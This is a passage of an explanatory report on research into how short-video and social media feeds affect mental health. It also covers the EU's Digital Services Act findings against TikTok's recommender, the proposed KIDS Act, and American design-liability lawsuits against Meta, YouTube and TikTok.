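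There is some evidence against treating the correlation as even a rough, perhaps slightly high, estimate of the effect. In the largest trial of leaving social media, described below, researchers also analysed the participants with the usual survey methods. Compared with the trial's results, the estimates from those methods were wrong in unpredictable directions.

Following the same people over time helps to show whether heavy viewing or low mood comes first. Suppose a study compares people who felt equally well in January. If those who watched more then feel worse in June, that is some evidence that viewing affects mood. If people who felt worse in January watch more in June, low mood may be driving them to the app. Both can be true at once, and a change in someone's life between the two dates can still produce a misleading pattern.

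Studies like this are scarce for short video. *Longitudinal Associations of Active Versus Passive TikTok Use with Depression* examines how depression relates to active use, such as commenting, and to passive watching. The distinction matters for these feeds because most views pass without a like or a comment. But even if active users were less depressed, that wouldn't show that pressing like more often would improve their mood, because people who feel well may be more sociable.

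The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* found few studies that followed TikTok users over time, and those had methodological weaknesses. One surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months. The best-known recent study of teenagers, by Cheng and colleagues in Manchester, is much larger but covers social media more broadly. It found little or no effect on teenagers' mental health and is now central to the dispute over whether social media harms them.

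### Giving up the app for a few weeks

In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some people to stop using the short-video app Douyin for four weeks, paid others to switch off its personalised recommendations, and left a control group alone. Unexpectedly, those who stopped reported lower mental health than the control group. Their cognitive ability didn't change, and they used Douyin about as much afterwards as they would have anyway.

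One explanation is that people who left by themselves missed the app's entertainment and company. In the American experiment on willingness to pay, students found leaving TikTok alone much worse than leaving it together. Timing may also have mattered. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao et al., 2022), a registry entry evidently for the same trial, dates it to May to July 2022, when China still had strict Covid restrictions and many people had little else to do.

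Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, planned a second Douyin trial for December 2024 and January 2025. Participants would report their loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep each week. The researchers would check participants' online status on Douyin eight times a day and collect screenshots of their phone use, which would also show whether people who gave up Douyin had moved to another short-video app. Gong et al. (2025), in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, planned to study about 900 undergraduates in the four weeks before their exams, using the university's records of attendance, results and mental health.

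Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of leaving social media, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app, and paid a random 27% to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The rest stayed off for only the first week, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. Afterwards, people rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

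| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where it would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Change in time on that app, minutes a day | −37 | −20 |
| Change in time on all apps, minutes a day | −9 | close to 0 |

The average improvement across both apps and all three feelings was equivalent to about four people in 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is solid, but the Instagram result stopped being statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

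People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so the trial compared Instagram with its substitutes rather than with life offline. If ranking by engagement did the same harm on every app, a trial of leaving only one could easily miss it. Instagram had launched Reels in the United States only that August, so the trial tested mostly photos and stories. Meta's researchers took part, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

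Most other trials are smaller. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* describes an earlier review of seven randomised trials, in five of which cutting down or quitting reduced depression. Studies without a random comparison group are much weaker evidence. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 18- to 24-year-olds could choose to take a one-week break from apps including TikTok, while the researchers recorded their phone use. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), objected that people who chose the break knew how they were expected to feel afterwards. He called the numbers "literally meaningless" because there was no control group. That goes too far, because the phone records are useful whatever people expected, but their expectations could explain the improvement in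 symptoms.

The trials also provide almost no evidence about children under 16, the age group that worries people most. According to ScienceBlog, Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers looked for every randomised experiment on restricting social media that measured wellbeing and found 40, none of which had a participant under 16.

EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes a British government pilot in May 2026 in which 309 households with children aged 13 to 17 tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or removing the apps. All three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, though many teenagers felt cut off from friends. The pilot was not designed to establish causes, according to the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), but the results are a good reason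 to run a trial that is, particularly of the curfew, which would leave daytime contact with friends intact.

### Changing the feed and leaving the app

When people quit an app in a trial, they give up the ranking, the videos, the comments and the time spent on the app together. Researchers can find out whether the ranking matters only by changing the feed. The few public trials that have done this on short-video apps all switched off personalisation.

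*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) studied 612 TikTok users in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act lets people choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. Over two weeks, turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

The trial's finding of "no measurable effect" makes a large effect within two weeks unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one, or one that takes months to build up. If the researchers split the 612 people into two equal groups, the margin of error for a simple comparison would be about 0.16 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect of leaving Facebook. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would narrow the margin, but reducing it to 0.05 would still take thousands of people.

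In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 people used TikTok's normal feed for a week, then a less personalised feed for a week. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it, and reported more control over their use but less enjoyment. Whether this improved their wellbeing depends on what they did with the extra time. Everyone used the two feeds in the same order, so some of the change could come from filling in a survey every day.

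The Douyin trial had a similar result. People who lost personalisation used Douyin less, even after the four weeks ended. They felt they worked or studied more efficiently, and they came to view the app more negatively. Unlike those who quit altogether, they did not report worse mental health, which suggests that users may tolerate a duller feed better than having no feed.

None of these trials changed what the feed optimises. Without a profile of the viewer, an app will probably still pick videos that have held many other people's attention, so switching off personalisation only tests the effect of tailoring the feed to the viewer. To test the objective, a company would have to keep the tailoring and change the weights, for example by counting a dislike as 500 points instead of 10, and then measure sleep and mood as well as retention. Companies routinely run tests of this kind. Meta tried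 its survey-based ranking on more than ten million people. If it had asked a small share of them a few questions about mood, outsiders would have learned more than they did from all three of these trials.

The best evidence on changing the ranking comes from apps built mainly around posts rather than short videos. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts and reliable news. Political hostility fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, but wellbeing didn't change. Since the trial detected such a small change in hostility, it would probably have detected an effect on wellbeing as large as that of leaving Facebook, though mood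 is harder to measure than political attitudes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding hostile content can make people feel worse. For six weeks, they hid rude and hostile posts and comments on the same three sites from some of 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in this group compared with people whose feeds weren't filtered for hostility. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no effect, so gaps in the feed didn't cause the rise.

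The researchers think this happened because hostile posts often come from friends or people on one's own political side, so hiding the posts cuts users off from those people. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was 0.17 among people who mainly used Facebook but only 0.01 among those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics rather than friends. Short-video feeds also show mostly strangers' posts, so the same filter might do little harm on TikTok. The trial was fairly small, and 664 people are too few to establish such a surprising result. It is still a good reason to test whether a "healthier" ranking helps before assuming that it does, as should have been done with the sleep reminders.

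Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of three ways of ranking posts with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. People had a positive experience with the two alternatives to engagement ranking and saw less contentious content. The positive experience is evidence of satisfaction, but people can enjoy using a feed without it improving their wellbeing outside the app.

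### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch are the strongest advocates of the view that social media does substantial harm. In a chapter for the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate two questions. The product safety question is whether ordinary use puts adolescents at substantially higher risk of depression and anxiety, or regularly exposes them to serious direct harm. The historical question is whether social media caused the decline in young people's mental health during the 2010s.

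Their case on safety draws on surveys of young people, reports from parents, teachers and clinicians, and internal documents from TikTok and other companies. They note that the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media, including about an hour and a half on TikTok. The argument is strongest on direct harms. A teenager who receives threats or sees videos encouraging self-harm has been seriously harmed, whether or not the average mood of all teenagers changes. The argument is weaker where it relies on people's beliefs about what causes depression or anxiety, since parents and teachers who have heard for years that phones cause anxiety may blame a phone for anxiety that has another cause.

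Sceptics point to the small correlation between hours watched and wellbeing, the weak or absent effects in Cheng's Manchester study, and trials in which quitting improves mood by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Brown adds that newspapers and experts once warned of similar harms from comics and television, and that only 12% to 16% of American teenagers report problematic use of the apps. Even 12% is a great many teenagers, though, and while past false alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence, they aren't evidence about TikTok.

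Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* observes that the two sides have been arguing about different questions. An app could be unsafe for many teenagers without measurably changing the average questionnaire answer. But there are also real disagreements about how to interpret the trials.

These trials take individuals off an app while their friends stay on it. Haidt and Rausch argue, according to NYU Stern's summary, that teenagers are in a collective trap because they can't leave without losing their social lives. If so, the trials understate the benefit of a whole school leaving. The Douyin result fits this argument, but it also fits the simpler view that people enjoy the app and miss it. Randomly assigning whole schools or year groups to leave the app or stay on it would distinguish between the two explanations.

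The sides also disagree about what counts as small. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average 0.27 improvement in wellbeing from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. That benefit is worth having at almost no cost, but it is far too small for someone who is seriously depressed. Allcott and colleagues also compare their Instagram result with the 0.37 standard deviation decline in young Americans' mental health between 2008 and 2022. They warn against treating the ratio as the share of the decline that Instagram caused, because a few weeks without an app can't reproduce the effects of growing up with it.

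On present evidence, the sceptics are right that adults who quit for a few weeks gain little on average. But their best evidence doesn't cover 13-year-olds who have used these feeds for years, and nobody has run the trials that would justify the same conclusion for that group. Haidt and Rausch's best evidence is mostly not experimental.

### What an average can hide

A small average effect can conceal serious harm to a few users. If an app lowered everyone's mood by 0.05 standard deviations, hardly anyone would notice. The average would be the same if the app had no effect on 19 people in 20 but lowered the mood of the twentieth by a full standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to the bottom sixth. People's moods would be spread only about 2% more widely in the second case, which most trials would miss. Gains for some users can also offset losses for others.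 If one person in ten lost a full standard deviation and half of all users gained a tenth of one, the average would again be a loss of 0.05.

The Instagram trial provides tentative evidence of such differences. Women aged 18 to 24 who left the app improved by 0.111 standard deviations, and no other group improved by half as much. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so the result needs confirming.

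In the trial that hid hostile posts, too, some people may have got much worse while others barely changed. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. If everyone had worsened equally, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and scores followed a bell curve, that share could have risen by only about 6 points on either questionnaire. Chance and the uneven distribution of such scores could explain part of the gap.

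The same kind of video can also help someone at first and harm them later. The University of Minnesota quotes Ashlee Milton, who studied people watching mental health content on TikTok. Many told her that the information and the contact with others in similar situations had helped them, but the feed kept supplying more of the same, and at some point it became distressing. A survey of these people in their first week would show a benefit that a survey a few months later might not.

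Body image is probably the clearest case. Nguyen's review found no overall link between short videos and body image or self-esteem, and suggests this is because videos and creators vary. But in an experiment by Rachel Hogg and Madison Blackburn, described by Dolan, women who watched pro-anorexia videos from TikTok were less satisfied with their bodies immediately afterwards. Other videos make some viewers feel better about how they look, and the two effects may roughly cancel out on average. A feed can also move a viewer from one kind of video to the other. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, report that in their earlier field experiment, social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity.

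## The European Union's cases against TikTok's feed

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms must look for serious risks in their own design, including risks to a minority of users, and reduce the ones they find. A regulator does not have to prove that a feed makes the average viewer unhappy. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, made three accusations against TikTok in 2026. In November it challenged how TikTok ranks videos and asked the company to stop using viewing time to choose them, which would remove the app's most abundant signal.

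### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The extra duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million, according to the Associated Press report *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026). Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The law journal eucrim describes systemic risks as coming from a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than from individual pieces of content. A design that keeps showing sad videos to the same person may therefore be a systemic risk, even though a single sad video is not.

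Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that it also requires a platform to consider how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. Under Article 35, the platform's remedies must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and suited to the particular risk. A company can therefore break Article 34 by failing to assess a risk properly, even if the harm later turns out to be small, and Article 35 by responding to a risk it has found with measures that don't work.

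A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional conclusion after an investigation. TikTok can still contest it by examining the documents in the file and replying in writing. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still holds its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Cases can also end in a settlement. In December 2025, the Commission closed a dispute with TikTok over advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Because the Commission both makes the accusation and decides on it, TikTok would get an independent hearing only by taking a final decision to court.

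The maximum fine depends on whose turnover the Commission counts. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, applies the 6% to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. That would make the maximum about $11 billion. It would be lower if the Commission counted only TikTok's turnover, which the company does not publish.

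### The findings of February and July

The February finding concerned what the Commission calls addictive design: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features constantly reward people with new content and can shift the brain into "autopilot mode". This resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which an impulsive self keeps watching after the viewer has had enough.

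The Commission faulted TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents. Its view of the screen-time tools fits a test TikTok ran, described in Kentucky's lawsuit, in which prompts cut teenagers' use by a minute and a half a day.

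The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. The design of the breaks would matter a lot, because the celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese platform raised late-night viewing. TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

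The July finding was mainly about who can see a child's account, and had little to do with the feed. The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that children aged 13 to 15 can easily switch a private account to a public one. *EU warns TikTok over child safety lapses* (2026) reports that even a private account is easy to find through other users' follower lists. The Commission argued that this exposes children to unwanted contact, cyberbullying and predators, and told TikTok to change its default settings. TikTok's reply was much milder than in February. The company said it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively with the Commission", and called protecting minors "a goal we share".

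### Rabbit holes made of lawful videos

On 6 November the Commission turned to the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. Its press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. If someone keeps watching or liking videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as a sign that they want more, according to the press release. A girl who can't look away from such videos because she is unhappy with her body produces the same long watch times as someone who enjoys them.

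The Commission accused TikTok of failing to adequately assess how its algorithm may lead people into rabbit holes, and of taking measures against them that were not "proportionate, reasonable and effective". Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly.

Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content. Using these videos made the case harder to prove but was a cleaner test of the recommender, because better moderation would not have removed any of them. Officials stressed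 that they were not asking TikTok to take anything down.

TikTok has three main safeguards against such loops, and the Commission found all of them wanting:

- "Dispersion" mixes other subjects into the feed. The Commission says that it doesn't reduce the repetition enough.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission says that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over people's "choice to see less of certain content".

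A refresh would probably wear off if nothing else changed. The system quickly starts learning again from the same person, who may well linger on the same videos. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, reports that in some of Amnesty International's tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some of them about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

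Dispersion can also work as designed and still leave a lot of repetition. If a rule only prevents two sad videos from playing in a row, sad videos could still fill half the feed. For someone who watches 540 videos a day, as the teenager in TikTok's holdout test did, that would be 270 sad videos. A rule that allowed one sad video in every five would still let through 108 a day.

The finding about "not interested" is harder to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' audit, in which rejected topics returned, if at all, only after the accounts began watching them again. Both results could be right if the button works at first and later viewing gradually overrides it. The dispute would then be partly about how long a person's request should last. Someone who rejects weight-loss videos on Monday and watches one to the end on Thursday may have changed her mind, or she may still want to avoid them.

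Outsiders can't yet check the Commission's evidence because officials are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Officials also said that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Knowing how many accounts the 20,000 videos came from would help. At 540 videos a day, they could be 37 days of one person's feed, or the first 200 videos from each of 100 accounts. A few long histories would be better evidence that the safeguards wear off, while many short ones would better show how often rabbit holes form.

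The published material is also mostly about exposure. Officials say that a chain of hundreds or thousands of similar videos has "a negative impact on people's mental well-being", but few trials have changed a short-video feed and then measured mental health, and those have found little. TikTok's duty to assess risk requires it to investigate a plausible danger before anyone has proved it, but a remedy can be proportionate only in relation to some estimate of the harm.

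TikTok replied that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture". It added that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok did not specify in its published reply which statements it considered inaccurate. If it means that viewing time is only one of many predictions in its formula, that is true, but viewing time could still dominate the ranking.

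### What TikTok's own risk report measured

In its 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content". According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges in the assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when every video complies with the rules. This makes it hard for TikTok to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

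TikTok rated the risk of concentrated content only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covered extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity "Medium-High" and its probability "Likely". It rated the overall risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. These ratings are too broad to show how much of the risk comes from the recommender, or whether dispersion accounts for any of the improvement.

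Isola finds that the evidence for the lower rating does not address the problem. TikTok cited its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removals don't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok measured how many people adopt its user tools, not what the tools change. It did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". For adults, it attributed risks partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which shifts attention from the feed to the viewer.

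Isola would judge a safeguard by whether it leads to fewer and shorter runs of videos that are harmful because they repeat. TikTok is unusually well placed to measure this. Its holdout test in the United States compared a similar safeguard with the old algorithm on about 15 million people. The test would have shown how much the safeguard reduced repetition if TikTok had counted repeated videos.

### A feed without viewing time

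The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Ending the use of viewing time would be the most radical of these changes.

In the first section's example of two invented videos, the app scores a like at 10 points and each second of watching at 0.1. Video A has a 4% chance of a like and an expected 30 seconds of watching, and video B has a 5% chance and 20 seconds. If the viewer has also told the app that she is interested in B's subject, the app may add half a point to B's score.

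| What counts | Video A | Video B | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and viewing time | 3.4 | 2.5 | A |
| Likes, viewing time and stated interest | 3.4 | 3.0 | A |
| Likes only | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Likes and stated interest | 0.4 | 1.0 | B |

Adding an explicit preference changes nothing here while viewing time stays in the formula. Removing viewing time is enough to put B first.

Removing viewing time from the formula also makes dislikes count for more. Suppose the chances of a like were reversed, to 5% for A and 4% for B, while A remained ten times as likely to get a dislike (0.2% against 0.02%). With viewing time in the formula, B would come first only if a dislike subtracted more than 611 points. Without viewing time, 56 points would be enough.

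The drawback is that the system has much less to learn from. Someone who watched 120 videos a day and reacted at the average rates in Kuaishou's public data would give about two likes a day and one dislike every 17 days. Many people press nothing for weeks, so the app would have to guess their tastes from what others like. Their feeds would probably become duller. People watched less in the trials that switched off personalisation, and in one of them they also reported less enjoyment.

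Surveys could fill part of the gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) counts them as explicit input, along with selecting preferences and giving feedback, and Meta already predicts everyone's interests on Facebook Reels from a few thousand answers a day. But Meta's model makes those predictions largely from its estimates of engagement. So a great deal turns on what "disable" means, because a company can use viewing time for at least three purposes:

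- as evidence of someone's tastes, for instance to predict what she would say in a survey;
- as a source of points in the value formula;
- as the result that decides which version of the feed the company keeps after an A/B test.

If TikTok could not use viewing time even as evidence, it would struggle to build a survey model like Meta's, and the rule might weaken one of the better alternatives to ranking by engagement. If the rule covered only the value formula, TikTok could choose whatever weights on likes and survey answers kept people watching longest. The 2021 TikTok document suggests that the weight on likes was set in roughly this way. TikTok could also use close substitutes for viewing time, such as its predictions of whether someone will finish or skip a video, which both depend on how long the person watches.

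People can game explicit signals too. Creators would have more reason to beg for likes, and a hostile group could use dislikes to bury someone's videos. This objection is not decisive, since creators can also game viewing time, but the change would need new defences.

A more serious problem is that explicit preferences can lead users into the same rabbit hole. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, might give diet videos top ratings in a survey. The Commission's description of the loop includes liking as well as watching. Removing viewing time as a signal does little for people who want videos that are bad for them, though it helps those who can't look away from videos they don't want.

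A limit on repetition would help both groups, whatever signals the ranking used. It would also be easier to defend as proportionate, because it would leave most feeds unchanged, whereas removing viewing time would change the feeds of all 170 million users. But TikTok would have to decide which themes are sensitive and recognise them reliably. A strict limit could also keep people from videos that help them, such as other people's accounts of living with the same illness. TikTok could compare the two remedies in a randomised test, giving some users a feed ranked without viewing time and others a strict limit on repetition.

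### The KIDS Act and the word "solely"

Any order against TikTok would bind only TikTok. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed a general law for children, the EU KIDS Act. Officials told reporters that the act's rule on engagement signals came directly from the TikTok investigation.

The age limits got most of the attention. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts on social media or video-sharing platforms. 13- and 14-year-olds could have only a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and from 15 they could open an account themselves. Mini accounts would allow at most an hour a day, which parents could shorten but not extend, according to *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's German overview of the draft.

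The design rules protect everyone under 18. They cover recommender systems and prohibit features likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. A platform would have to apply the rules to every user, including adults, unless it had established that the person was over 18. Dreyer points out that the rules would also cover people who watch without an account, although the age limits for accounts would not affect them. The proposal excludes messaging services, non-profit encyclopaedias and educational repositories.

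Accounts differ on how strictly the act would limit the use of engagement signals. According to Martin, it would stop platforms from relying "solely" on these signals to recommend content to children. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which recommender systems "must drop implicit engagement signals for minors".

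The table above shows how much these versions differ. A feed that adds half a point for a stated interest no longer relies solely on engagement, but it still plays video A. A company could comply with Martin's version by asking teenagers to tick a few interests when they join and giving the answers a tiny weight. TikTok might argue that it already complies, because it predicts who will press "Not Interested", which is an explicit choice. Under Rijo's version, the feed would have to stop using viewing time, and video B would play.

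A rule that used the word "solely" could still work if it also set a minimum influence for explicit choices. Regulators could check this from outside the platform by having test accounts reject a subject and measuring how much of it they see over the next month. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which are not legally binding, move in this direction by recommending that user feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. KGI calls them the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. In its comments on the draft guidelines, KGI also wanted platforms to optimise for long-term user value, which it defines by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences".

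With the age limits in place, the signal rule would matter most for 15- to 17-year-olds. A 13-year-old with a mini account would have to stop after an hour, however well the feed held her attention, while a 16-year-old could watch for five hours.

The proposal is not yet law and needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Parliament may well want a tougher rule. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that one of Parliament's committees has called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors and an end to recommendations to minors based on profiling.

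### Slow cases and quick orders

The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in 2024, and officials say they spent two and a half years developing their tools for such work. TikTok has not had to change its feed because of the November finding, and may not have to for some time.

Dittmer welcomes the case but blames the delay on the DSA's design. The law relies on platforms' own reports about their risks and remedies, and regulators have to prove a breach without sufficiently clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards, including feeds based on preferences that users expressly state and an end to infinite scroll and autoplay. Companies would have to prove with specific evidence that they comply. Dittmer also criticises European governments for turning to bans on teenagers as a "quick-fix solution" that regulates children instead of companies.

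There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on companies, because they have the data and can run the experiments. Prescribing a design is riskier, because nobody has published a trial of a short-video feed ranked without viewing time. Regulators could instead set a standard for results, such as a maximum share of the feed that one sensitive theme may fill, and let companies work out which design meets it.

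China has moved faster than the EU, with less public testing of whether its measures work. In November 2024 its regulators began a campaign whose targets included "information cocoons", the narrow feeds that form when people mostly see what already interests them. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that by May 2025 Douyin had added a tool for reviewing recently viewed content and adjusting preferences. Kuaishou had also changed some of its features. That August, Beijing's internet regulator said it had ordered platforms, including these two, to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*, 2025). Douyin's published explanation left out the weights. An official at the national regulator had conceded in May that some of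 the new features were ineffective in use and that feeds still fell short of public expectations.

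## The American lawsuits over feed design

The dispute over feeds in the United States has mostly taken place in court. Individuals, school districts and states have sued the companies for harm to young users, and the companies have sued California over a law that restricts personalised feeds. The table shows the status of the main cases in December 2026. The settlements limit when and how long teenagers may watch, but no verdict or settlement has set rules for what a personalised feed may optimise.

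| Case | Money | Teenagers' feeds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | $6 million | No change ordered | Both companies have appealed |
| States against Meta | $12 billion, plus about $5 billion on conditions | Personalised unless the teenager switches | Settled, with the judge's approval |
| Alabama against TikTok | $100 million, plus up to $183.8 million on conditions | Personalised unless the teenager switches | Settled |
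| Meta, TikTok and Google against California | None | Not personalised unless a parent consents | State may enforce the law; companies have appealed |

### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a stranger's diet video harms a girl who watches it on TikTok, she usually can't sue TikTok for publishing it. Her lawyers have to base her case on something the company itself did.

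The lawsuits rest on the ordinary rule that a company must take reasonable care in designing its product. Autoplay, notifications and ranking for engagement are the company's own work. If these features led a girl to use the app compulsively, and that use harmed her, her lawyers can argue that the company is liable whatever the videos were about.

In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, who handles many of these cases, described the issue as whether a company may maximise its own benefit and advertising revenue at the expense of young users' health. *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that in November 2025 she let the first case go to trial, rejecting defences based on Section 230 and free speech. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western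 states, ruled more narrowly that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta therefore could not use it to stop a trial before it began.

Design is easiest to separate from content when a feature works the same way whatever is playing. Autoplay starts the next clip regardless of its subject, and a viewer could lose an hour's sleep to harmless cooking videos. But ranking affects viewers only through the videos it picks, so a teenager whose feed fills with sad clips can't explain how the ranking caused harm without describing the clips. The rabbit holes in the European Commission's case against TikTok would therefore be harder to put before an American jury than autoplay.

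### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She sued in July 2023, claiming that the platforms' design had made her use them compulsively as a child and had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the trial, which went ahead against Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube. The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

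Her lawyers challenged design features rather than any particular post. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, these features were infinite scroll, algorithmic amplification of content, autoplay and push notifications. Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately engineered them to maximise engagement at the expense of users' safety, especially that of minors.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) sets out what she had to prove. Two questions concern design: whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The other five concern warnings:

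- Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable platform have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in her harm?

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains the same seven questions. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury answered yes to all 14 questions. Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America.

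Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Meta's claim may well be true, and Instagram could still qualify even if much else had gone wrong in the plaintiff's life. Meta later argued that her addiction came from other people's content, such as messages, likes and photos. If a court agreed, Section 230 might protect the company. Google's spokesman called YouTube a "responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

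The jury considered one person who had used the platforms since childhood. Its verdict is therefore compatible with the small average benefits found in trials of quitting an app, and it provides little evidence about the typical user.

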